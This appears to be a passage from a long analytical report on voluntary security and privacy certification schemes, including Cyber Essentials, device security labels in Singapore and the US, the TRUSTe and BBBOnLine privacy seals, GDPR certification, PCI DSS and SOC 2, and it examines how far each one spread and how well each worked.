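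The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has two levels, according to DSIT, the government's science and technology department. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a certifier also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last 12 months. The company IASME has run the scheme since 2020 for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

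Since October 2014, soon after the Cyber Essentials scheme began, the UK government has required the certificate from suppliers on some central government contracts. Salesforce's *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate* describes these as contracts that involve personal data or certain computing products and services.

### Take-up after twelve years

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* counts 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, a combined 19% more than the year before. CyberSmart, a company that helps firms get certified, cites later government figures in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), with 46,245 basic and 15,185 Plus certificates issued in the year to June 2026. The government adds these to get 61,430, but every Plus holder must first earn the basic certificate, so the basic figure is the better count of certified organisations.

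| Size of business | Employees | Share certified, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–9 | 1.4% |
| Small | 10–49 | 7.4% |
| Medium | 50–249 | 24% |
| Large | 250 or more | 52% |

*A few certificates belong to charities and public bodies, so the true shares for businesses are slightly lower.*

Roughly 3% of Britain's 1.4 million or so businesses with employees hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. Few of the rest have considered and rejected it, because most don't know it exists. In the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2024, only 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme, although more than half of the large ones had.

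Most organisations that get a Cyber Essentials certificate renew it. SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Essentials Adoption Increases in 2025* reports that 7,557 of the 10,064 basic certificates issued in the first quarter of 2025 were renewals and 2,507 were new. At that rate, about 10,000 new holders join each year. If basic certificates grew by the same 19% as total certificates, the number of holders rose by about 6,000, so some 4,000 holders, or roughly one in eight, let their certificates lapse.

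Growth has continued at about 19% a year since then. At that pace, half of Britain's employers would be certified in about 16 years.

### Does the certificate make firms safer?

In October 2024, on the scheme's tenth anniversary, the government published the *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation*, which it had commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting. The evaluation includes a survey of 606 respondents that compared certified organisations with others that had never held the certificate. Certified organisations rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, while the others rated theirs at 3.7, Computer Weekly reports. Certified organisations also expected an attack to do them more reputational, financial and legal harm.

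DSIT took this as a sign that certified organisations understand the risks better. But worried organisations are also more likely to apply for a certificate, and this kind of comparison can't separate the two explanations. The UK government's own summary, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards, but opinions gathered from users are weak evidence for that.

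In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. But here too, firms that choose to get certified were probably already installing their updates. This is the reverse of adverse selection. It helps anyone using the certificate to pick a careful supplier, but it makes the benefit of certification itself hard to measure.

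Two other kinds of evidence avoid part of this problem. In 2015, researchers found that the five protections would have stopped 131 of 200 known software vulnerabilities, or about two thirds, according to *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), which revisited the question because attackers' methods had changed. The government usually claims a higher figure, around 80% of common threats, as Muncaster notes in *Cyber Essentials Breaks Quarterly Record for Certifications*.

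The other evidence comes from a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that security incidents then fell by around 80%. Self-selection matters less here because the company asked its whole network. But there was no comparison group, and the company had probably tightened other security measures too, which could explain part of the fall.

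### Why the contract rule did not spread further

The 1993 American order on efficient computers changed products that private customers also bought, but the British rule applies to the supplier's own systems. An IT company that gets certified to win a government contract becomes a safer supplier for all its customers, but those customers don't become certified. Its competitors have no reason to get certified unless they also want government work or their private customers start asking for it.

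Most shops, builders and restaurants will never bid for a central government contract. Few customers have heard of the certificate, so it does very little to help these businesses reach them. The fee is probably not what keeps them out, since the basic certificate costs only a few hundred pounds, plus the work of meeting the standard.

A contract rule can still spread if suppliers require the same certification of their own suppliers. Suppose the rule brings in 10,000 firms directly, and each certified firm brings in half a new firm on average. The first 10,000 bring in 5,000 more, which bring in 2,500, and the total approaches 20,000. If each firm brought in 0.9 new ones, the total would approach 100,000. At one or more, growth would continue until no firms were left to join. British take-up of about 3% after twelve years suggests that each certified firm brings in well under one new firm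 on average.

Large buyers have recently tried to raise uptake. If all 2,800 businesses in the wealth manager's network hold the Plus certificate, they account for nearly a fifth of the Plus certificates issued in the year to June 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) reproduces a request from the ministry's director of cyber defence that all industry partners reach the lowest level of its defence scheme by 31 December 2026. That level includes Cyber Essentials, and the director also wants suppliers to set suitable deadlines for their subcontractors.

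Several banks marked the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials with a joint statement on its importance. A bank's endorsement helps the scheme much less than a clause in the bank's supplier contracts that requires certification, because suppliers can ignore an endorsement without losing business.

Insurers offer some incentives for certification but could offer much larger ones. Small firms that certify their whole organisation can get a modest amount of cyber insurance included. If insurers believed that the certificate itself caused most of the 92% gap in claims, they would have a strong reason to give certified firms much cheaper cover.

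### Britain's attempts to mark connected devices

The British Standards Institution (BSI) has run the Kitemark, a mark of product quality, since 1903. In May 2018 it introduced a version for connected devices, based on its own testing. Shoppers normally have to learn what a new device mark means, whereas the Kitemark was already familiar. But manufacturers had to pay for the private test, which had no legal force, and they could sell insecure devices just as easily without the mark.

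That October the government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for manufacturers. HP and Centrica Hive, which made smart heating controls, signed up first. Few manufacturers followed the most basic advice, which was to give the public a way to report security flaws. In 2018 the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than one in ten makers of consumer devices did so, and by 2020 the share was still about one in five.

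The government also considered a compulsory label that manufacturers and retailers would have filled in themselves, without a certifier. *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021), a study of smart home security, suggests that the government moved away from the idea because responses to its consultation differed widely. By October 2020 the government had decided to legislate instead.

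The law took effect in April 2024 and turned three of the code's 13 guidelines into requirements. Makers of consumer devices may not use the same default password on every unit, must explain how to report security problems, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The other ten guidelines remain voluntary. Regulators can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Every device on sale must now meet the three requirements, so the compliance rate depends on how well regulators enforce the law.

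The code had more influence abroad than on British manufacturers in its first years. It became the basis of a European standard, EN 303 645, which Singapore then used for its label.

### Singapore's label

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. Labels show one to four asterisks, and manufacturers choose which level to apply for.

| Level | What the device needs | Who checks |
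|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default password, software updates, a way to report flaws | The manufacturer declares it |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | The manufacturer declares it |
| 3 | Level 2, a secure design process and analysis of the device's software | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Level 3 and an organised attempt to break in | An approved laboratory |

*3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (The Straits Times, December 2020) reported that four products from three brands carried the label, all at Level 1. They were priced similarly to unlabelled rivals, so the label did not yet bring a visible premium.

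The telecoms regulator then required every Wi-Fi router sold for use in Singapore to meet Level 1 by 2 May 2022, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) Registration*. An agency official told Cybersecurity Magazine that routers were singled out because an attacker who controls one can reach everything else in the home.

By October 2022 the scheme had labelled more than 200 devices. *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022), a presentation by another agency official, breaks them down by type, and its figures imply that just over half were routers. The rest, close to 100 devices, carried a label that no law required. About 84% of applications were for Level 1.

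Lim also gives a reason why a rule for routers might help spread the label to other products. Manufacturers applying for Level 1 for the first time took 60 days on average, mostly because they had to change the product and set up a support policy, while experienced applicants took two days. A company that has already labelled a router can therefore label its smart plugs with much less work, just as architects who learned the LEED standard on city buildings could offer it to private clients.

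Singapore's scheme had labelled 870 products by mid-February 2026, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The factsheet gives no figure for how many device models are on sale. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* listed only 516 products at about the same time, probably because labels last three years and many early ones have expired. The ten newest entries were all routers, nine of them by Asus.

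All nine of those Asus routers had Level 2 labels, one level above the legal minimum. Less than three weeks later the government announced that Level 2 would become compulsory for routers by the end of 2027. It is also reviewing whether to require labels on other devices, such as internet-connected cameras. Camera makers therefore have a reason to join now.

The label also has value abroad. Since January 2026, a labelled device has counted as meeting the British device law, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025). Singapore has similar agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea and Japan, according to CAICT, a Chinese research institute. A manufacturer that would not apply for Singapore alone, with its population of about six million, may find one application worthwhile if it covers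 six countries.

Nobody has shown that Singapore's homes are safer as a result. The agency tracks the number of infected devices. A global operation against hackers found about 2,700 in Singapore, including routers, but a single count isn't enough to establish a trend.

### The American label

The Biden administration announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023 and compared it to Energy Star. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, would own the mark. The packaging would also carry a code that shoppers could scan for details such as how long the manufacturer promises security updates.

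The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) records strong support for making the labeling scheme voluntary. A trade association for home technology installers argued that it had to be voluntary to gain momentum. The FCC agreed and adopted the scheme in March 2024.

Private certifiers, called label administrators, would decide which products qualified. One of them, the lead administrator, would also recommend standards, tests and a label design. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, as lead administrator. The White House launched the mark the following month, although manufacturers could not yet apply for it.

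UL Solutions delivered its recommendations in June 2025. It emerged the same month that the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, had ordered a national security investigation into the company. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China, and that the FCC paused the programme. The certification arm of the wireless industry's trade association left in August. UL Solutions resigned as lead administrator on 19 December, saying it had delivered many of the role's foundations.

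The FCC took until April 2026 to appoint a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices. In October the FCC put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge of the rollout and asked for public comments on the details. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists open questions, including what the label should look like, when it should expire and how to deal with products that break the rules. The FCC has proposed renewal every three years, with comments due by 23 December 2026.

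The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark still has no final security requirements more than three years after its announcement. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) confirmed in August that conditionally approved administrators could not yet authorise anyone to use the label. The FCC currently expects labelled products to reach shops by late 2027 (Collins, *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, 2026).

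### Why one label moved and the other stalled

Singapore's agency helped pay for its scheme by running the label itself and charging no application fees for the first year. The FCC offered no money. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) requires the label administrators to share the lead administrator's costs and states that ioXt "accepts the risk of loss". The administrators have to spend money for years before they can charge manufacturers for labels. Energy Star, by comparison, has its own federal funding.

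The fee waiver is unlikely to explain much of Singapore's growth, since only four products were on sale with the label two months into the waiver. The router rule probably mattered more. It gave every router maker a reason to learn the process, and none had to worry that competitors would avoid paying for the mark. The timing fits this explanation, but the new scheme would have grown somewhat anyway, and some manufacturers wanted the label for other reasons, since they also got it for devices the rule didn't cover.

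American manufacturers may face a legal risk if they join. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC declined to create a safe harbour, which would have protected participating companies from lawsuits. If hackers break into a labelled camera, its owner could sue and use the label as evidence that the manufacturer had promised security.

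The American scheme is also harder to enter. Singapore lets a manufacturer start by declaring that its device meets three simple requirements, some of which buyers can check themselves, such as the one on passwords. The American mark has a single level, and an accredited laboratory must test the device, its mobile app and its cloud services. EPA made Energy Star easy to enter at first, and the scheme certified the petrol-powered alarm clock. If a security label started with checks that weak, parents could trust a camera that lets strangers watch their children.

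Well-known brands were willing to go first in both Singapore and the United States. Google, Asus, TP-Link and Philips were among the early participants in Singapore. Amazon, Best Buy, Google, LG and Samsung promised in 2023 to support the American mark, but their support can't do much for it while they aren't allowed to use it.

It is unclear whether shoppers would reward either label. *Security Update Labels* (2019) asked more than 1,400 people to choose between invented products with different features. For products that seemed risky, a guarantee of updates mattered twice as much as other important features. But the choices were hypothetical, and the Fairtrade experiments suggest that what people say they want is a poor guide to what they pay for.

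Government ownership and foreign recognition did not keep Finland's voluntary cybersecurity label open. Singapore had recognised the label since 2021, but the Finnish government closed it on 31 July 2025. EU security rules for wireless devices took effect the next day and probably left the label with little to add.

Federal purchasing may still help the American mark. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2025 kept a Biden administration plan for federal agencies to require the mark, from 4 January 2027, on the consumer devices they buy. If the FCC's forecast is right, no labelled devices will be available by then. The Energy Star logo, by contrast, was available for computers before its purchasing rule took effect.

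## Privacy seals

Websites display privacy seals to show that an outside body has approved how they handle visitors' personal data. Visitors can read a site's privacy policy, but they can't see who gets their email address afterwards. American companies and non-profits set up the two best-known seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, in the late 1990s, while regulators were considering whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. No government funded these seals or made them a condition of purchase, so they help show whether the threat of a law can make a scheme spread without a government sponsor.

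### Growth under the threat of a law

In the 1990s the United States had no general law on what websites could do with personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could punish a company for breaking its own privacy policy, but could not use this power against a company that had no policy. In 1998 the FTC found that 92% of a broad sample of commercial websites collected personal information, while only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it (FTC, *Privacy Online*, 2000). It asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, which Congress passed that year, and otherwise gave the industry more time to regulate itself.

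The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped found TRUSTe in 1997. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), the companies that founded it feared FTC regulation and preferred private certification. The Council of Better Business Bureaus, whose local branches handle complaints about businesses, launched the BBBOnLine privacy seal in March 1999.

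In July 1999, the FTC told Congress that TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees and BBBOnLine had 42, with over 300 applications waiting. That month the agency again chose to wait for the industry to act, but it called for more effort and promised to keep watching. Ten months later, TRUSTe's seal was on more than 1,200 sites and BBBOnLine's was on more than 450, belonging to 244 companies. Two rival seals from the accounting profession had 28 sites and six companies.

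### The survey of 2000

In early 2000 FTC staff surveyed a random sample of 335 American commercial sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. They compared each site's privacy policy with four principles: telling visitors how the site uses their data, letting them refuse some uses, letting them see or correct the data, and keeping it secure.

| Share of sites | Random sample | Busiest sites |
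|---|---|---|
| Any statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| A privacy seal | 8% | 45% |
| All four principles, sites with a seal | 52% | 56% |
| All four principles, sites without a seal | about 17% | about 30% |

*The last row is calculated from the FTC's other figures.*

Only 27 sites in the random sample had a seal, compared with 41 of the busiest sites. Sites with a seal had better policies on paper than sites without one, but nearly half of the sites with a seal missed at least one principle. The FTC also scored generously, giving full credit for access to a site that let visitors correct only their email address.

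The threat of a law had a much bigger effect on privacy statements than on seals. The share of sites with some statement about privacy rose from 14% to 88% in two years, although the FTC drew its two samples differently. A company could write a statement in an afternoon and show it to a regulator, whereas a seal cost money every year.

In May 2000 the FTC concluded, by a 3–2 vote, that the industry's efforts were not enough and asked Congress for a law covering all consumer websites. Commissioner Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*). A Senate committee discussed the report three days after its release, and most members seemed open to some kind of legislation, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

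### How the seals checked websites

Both seal programs charged the websites they approved. The highest yearly fee was $7,999 at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, Edelman reports, and small firms paid much less. BBBOnLine's lowest price was $225, according to Datamation.

TRUSTe relied mainly on websites to assess themselves and on users to complain. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. Several of its later rules repeated duties that sites already had, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and practices. It also required applicants to join a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

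TRUSTe rarely acted against its members, and had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and by its own account none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after users complained, and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users after promising not to.

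### Edelman's test

Customers usually can't find out how a certified firm behaves, which makes adverse selection hard to measure. Edelman addressed this problem with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

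Edelman then matched the ratings of about half a million popular websites with the two seals' membership lists.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful to a visitor only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

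TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with email forms or downloads, and controlled for traffic and type of site. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The result for BBBOnLine is weaker because it rests on three bad sites, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. A gap that size would arise by chance roughly one time in 14.

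TRUSTe disputed the findings on its blog, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as bad. It added that two of the companies Edelman had named were no longer members and that a third was on its list by mistake. The objection about privacy is partly fair, since TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. In a test, one member's form brought in 485 emails a week, which did not necessarily break the rules. Edelman answered that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The objection about the membership list is weaker, because visitors and researchers had only TRUSTe's own list to check.

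The seals most likely differed because of how they checked applicants. A company that intended to spam its visitors could easily pass TRUSTe's self-assessment, while joining BBBOnLine meant showing a local bureau its complaints record. These checks were slow, and BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications. Its website listed only 631 privacy certificates ever issued. The Better Business Bureaus also ran a Reliability seal, which had lighter checks and some 50,000 members. Edelman found that those members were somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

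### What happened when the threat receded

In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the agency's request for a privacy law and promised stronger enforcement of existing rules. Edelman's count of TRUSTe members, taken from archived copies of TRUSTe's website, covers the years before and after this change.

| Date | Sites with the TRUSTe seal | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
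| July 1998 | 61 | 0% |
| May 1999 | 430 | 1.6% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.2% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

*Edelman used each site's rating from about 2006 for every earlier year.*

TRUSTe's membership more than tripled in the eight months to January 2000, then stayed between about 1,200 and 1,600 for six years while the web grew much larger. The share of untrustworthy members rose. Early members that had gone out of business by 2006 may be missing from the ratings, so this rise is less certain than the single-year comparison.

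BBBOnLine fared worse and closed its privacy seal to new applicants before Edelman's paper came out in 2009. Edelman says this was because too few sites had joined.

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. By then it also sold seals for specific legal purposes, such as compliance with the 1998 children's privacy law, under which the FTC approves outside programmes to supervise websites. It had promised to recheck every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let members go on describing it as a non-profit. If TRUSTe had about 1,500 members throughout, as it did in early 2006, the alleged missed checks were roughly one in ten.

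TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. The settlement also required it to keep fuller records of its work on children's privacy for ten years. The FTC (2015) made the order final that March. TRUSTe stayed in business and renamed itself TrustArc in 2017.

### Certification inside European law

Europe tried to make privacy certification work by writing it into law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. Under Article 42, organisations can use a voluntary certificate to show that they comply, and Article 43 sets rules for the certifiers. A certificate lasts at most three years, according to *Article 42 Certification*.

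Several bodies have to act before a company can get a privacy seal. Someone writes the criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gives an opinion on the criteria or approves them for an EU-wide seal. A certifier must then get accredited before it can assess companies.

Luxembourg was the first country to introduce a GDPR certification mechanism, four years after the regulation took effect, according to its data protection authority (CNPD, *Luxembourg becomes the first country to introduce a certification mechanism*, 2022). Europrivacy became an EU-wide seal in October 2022, according to its owner (European Centre for Certification and Privacy, *Europrivacy*, 2022). The Dutch regulator approved a standard written by a firm called Brand Compliance, but the firm still needed accreditation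 before it could issue an official certificate.

The EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, now lists 14 approved sets of criteria. They belong to only ten owners, because some are new versions of the same scheme. Three owners have a seal for the whole EU: Brand Compliance, the German firm EuroPriSe and the owner of Europrivacy.

The register lists schemes, not certificates, so it doesn't show how many companies are certified. Visitors can search Europrivacy's public registry for a particular certificate but can't see a total. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) announced that "many more" certificates were issued in 2025, without giving a number, and that several certifiers completed their accreditation that year. The total is probably small, since businesses said in 2024 that few companies used GDPR certification. They blamed the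 slow and complex process of developing schemes.

### Why legal recognition brought so few certificates

Delay explains the slow start, but Europrivacy has been approved since 2022 and certification still brings only a modest legal benefit. A certificate does not reduce a company's legal responsibility, though regulators may consider it when they set a fine. CNPD's *GDPR Certification* explains that a certificate can make a penalty less severe if the company can also show what protections it put in place, but does not guarantee that the company will avoid a sanction.

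If a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a €1 million fine, a certificate that cuts the fine by a fifth would save it an average of €200 a year, far less than an audit is likely to cost. Companies that expect large fines would gain much more, but they are also the most likely to have trouble passing.

A legal definition did far more for organic food than for privacy seals, because American law lets only certified farms, apart from the smallest, use the word "organic". Every company in Europe must obey the GDPR with or without a certificate, and any company may say that it complies. A GDPR certificate also covers only particular uses of data, such as a payroll service or a customer database, so few companies can present it as approval of everything they do.

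Business customers could have created demand for certificates, but few have a reason to insist on one. The GDPR requires a company to choose suppliers that will protect the data it hands over, and a certificate is one way for a supplier to show that it will. But the company and supplier must sign a contract anyway, and in 2021 the European Commission published standard contract terms that anyone can use for free.

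In August 2026, the EDPB was still trying to persuade companies to get certified. Its factsheet *GDPR certification* (2026) lists the benefits as trust, easier compliance and better risk management. It does not list lost sales as a risk of going without a certificate.

### Certificates for sending data abroad

A certificate might be worth more to companies that move data between countries, because European law restricts exports of personal data. According to Europrivacy, in April 2026 the EDPB allowed companies outside Europe to use a version of Europrivacy's criteria as a legal basis for receiving this data. Here too, companies can use standard contract terms for free instead.

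The members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, had already endorsed a similar system, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, in 2011. A company that passes an outside check can show, in every participating country, that it meets a common standard. TRUSTe became the first approved certifier in 2013, and IBM was the first company it certified.

Around 2020 the system still had only a few dozen certified companies, most of them American. Japan and Singapore accepted the certificate as a legal basis for exporting data, but few other countries did, and the United States put hardly any limits on data exports anyway. The participating governments have since moved the system out of APEC so that countries elsewhere can join. It began issuing certificates under its new name, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, in 2025.

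### A vanished threat or indifferent buyers

One explanation for the stalled American seals is that the threat of a law had acted as their sponsor, and they lost it when the FTC backed down. The founders' motives fit this explanation, as does the jump in TRUSTe's membership after the FTC demanded more effort in July 1999.

TRUSTe's membership stalled before the threat of a law faded. It had 1,527 members in August 2000, just after the FTC had asked for a law, and only 1,550 the following January, though the threat was then at its height. Membership fell by about a fifth in 2002, after the FTC dropped its request, but the dotcom crash was also closing many websites, and membership had recovered by 2006. Perhaps the industry lost interest earlier, when the FTC announced that seals had failed to make a law unnecessary.

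The threat of a law also gave most individual companies little reason to buy a seal, because if seals prevented the law, websites without them would escape it too. Suppose a privacy law would cost each of 1,000 ordinary websites $20,000 a year, and each extra seal makes the law 0.01 percentage points less likely. A seal then saves the industry $2,000 a year but saves the company that bought it only $2. A giant company that expects the law to cost it $20 million would save $2,000 and might well buy a seal. That may partly explain why 45% of the busiest sites had a seal and only 8% of the random sample did, though the fee also mattered less to big companies.

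Some evidence counts against the other explanation, that customers never cared about seals. In one survey that the FTC cited, 57% of internet users said they had avoided a shopping site because they were unsure how it would use their data. Surveys like this exaggerate what people do, as the Fairtrade experiments showed, but companies' behaviour is stronger evidence. Hundreds of firms renewed their TRUSTe seals every year after the threat had gone, and a firm could easily test whether the seal increased sales by showing it to only some visitors. Edelman also cites research on price comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

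Some customers responded to seals, but probably not to the difference between a strict seal and a lax one. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine looked equally reassuring on a checkout page, and few shoppers would have known which one inspected its members. A company could therefore get much the same benefit from TRUSTe with less scrutiny. Edelman suggests that a lax seal can survive for years if customers are slow to learn, because trustworthy early members, such as Microsoft in TRUSTe's case, lend their reputation to companies that join later.

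## Security audits demanded by customers

Few customers insisted on a privacy seal, but companies regularly lose business because they lack a security audit. Shops that take payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), introduced in 2004. Software companies that want large customers usually need a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses how well they protect the data they handle. No government runs either scheme. A handful of card networks enforce PCI DSS, while the demand for SOC 2 comes from thousands of companies.

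### How the card networks reached the shops

PCI DSS has 12 main requirements for protecting card data. For example, a shop may not keep a card's PIN or three-digit security code. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a joint council in 2006 to maintain the standard, but each network still enforces it.

A card network deals mainly with banks, so it enforces the standard through them. The bank that handles a shop's card payments, called the acquirer, must make sure that the shop and its suppliers comply. If they don't, Visa can charge the bank, according to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*. The bank has to pay, and is not allowed to tell the shop that Visa imposed the penalty on the shop. But the bank can use its own contract with the shop to recover the money or to stop processing the shop's card payments. A shop that ignores the standard therefore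 risks losing card payments, which few shops could survive.

This chain of contracts did not produce quick compliance by itself. In March 2006 only 12% of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied. That December, Visa announced that it would pay $20 million to banks whose merchants complied early, and charge monthly fines of $5,000 to $25,000 for each large or mid-sized merchant that missed its 2007 deadline (Finextra, *Visa introduces $20m acquirer incentive programme for PCI compliance*). From October 2007, banks would also lose their discounts on fees for card payments at merchants that did not comply.

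The discounts were worth far more than the fines. A fine of $25,000 a month comes to $300,000 a year, while eWeek reported that the lower fees could save the largest merchants $10 million to $20 million a year. According to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*, Visa needed the discounts because the threat of fines had worked so poorly, and it still softened its terms slightly as the deadline approached.

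| Share of American merchants with proven compliance | Largest (over 6 million Visa payments a year) | Mid-sized (1 to 6 million) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 12% | no figure |
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| September 2007 | 65% | no figure |
| December 2007 | 77% | 62% |

*Visa's figures, from Finextra, iTnews' *Visa* and Digital Transactions' *Visa Reports Mid-Sized Merchants Are Making PCI Progress*.*

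The new programme can't explain all of this growth. Compliance among the largest merchants had already tripled in the nine months before it began, and small online shops, which the programme didn't target, reached 54% compliance by the end of 2007. But it is hard to find another cause for the jump among mid-sized merchants from 15% to 62% in a year.

Visa also had few firms to persuade. The 326 largest merchants and 709 mid-sized ones handled 63% of its American payments, and their banks did much of the persuading. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, has to reach more than a million British businesses.

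### Compliance between audits

Visa counted merchants that had passed a check, which doesn't mean they stayed compliant. In the SC Magazine article that iTnews republished, Prat Moghe, whose company sold data-auditing tools, said most of the large merchants had not even found all the places where they stored card data.

Later surveys by Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses firms against PCI DSS, gave some support to this criticism. Verizon checked companies between their yearly audits, and nearly 80% failed, according to its *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015). The share that passed rose to 55.4% in 2016, according to Information Security Buzz, then slipped to 52.5% in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *Verizon*. These are Verizon's own clients, so the figures can't be compared directly with Visa's, but they suggest that a company with a valid audit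 had roughly an even chance of being out of compliance a few months later. Many of the failures may have been small, though, because a company fails if it misses any one requirement.

Verizon also found that none of the companies whose card breaches it investigated was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of all companies were failing anyway, and investigators search a hacked company much harder than auditors search other companies. Still, the finding matters to banks. Visa may waive a bank's penalty if an investigation finds no sign that the shop was breaking the rules before the breach, but a lenient audit won't protect the bank if the investigation finds violations.

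Many shops now avoid much of the compliance work by never holding card numbers, because payment companies such as Stripe replace the number with a substitute code before it reaches the shop. Visa no longer asks eligible merchants to prove compliance if at least 75% of their payments go through chip terminals or comparable technology.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, introduced SOC 2 around 2010. Accountants had already spent years writing reports on payroll processors and similar firms, for customers who needed to trust those firms' financial records. SOC 2 extended this kind of report to data. It covers security and, if the company chooses, whether the service stays available, whether it processes data correctly, how it protects confidential information, and how it handles personal information.

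The company first lists its risks and the controls it uses against them. It also describes its systems in writing, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. An independent accounting firm then judges whether the controls suit the risks and, in the more demanding "Type 2" report, tests whether they worked over several months. The final report contains the auditor's opinion, the managers' statement, the system description, and a list of every control with the auditor's test and its result.

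In *Delve into compliance theatre*, Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who has worked under several such regimes, gives an example of how an auditor tests a company's claim that it collects laptops from staff who leave. The auditor asks how many people left during the period, is told 117, picks some of them from the list, and asks when the company got each laptop back. McKenzie says a brief silence and some frantic messages often follow.

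A SOC 2 report isn't a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A company can fail several tests and still receive a report that lists the failures, and the customer has to decide whether they matter. The report gives a careful reader much more information than a mark on a website, but two companies with SOC 2 reports may have promised quite different things.

### How one customer's demand spreads

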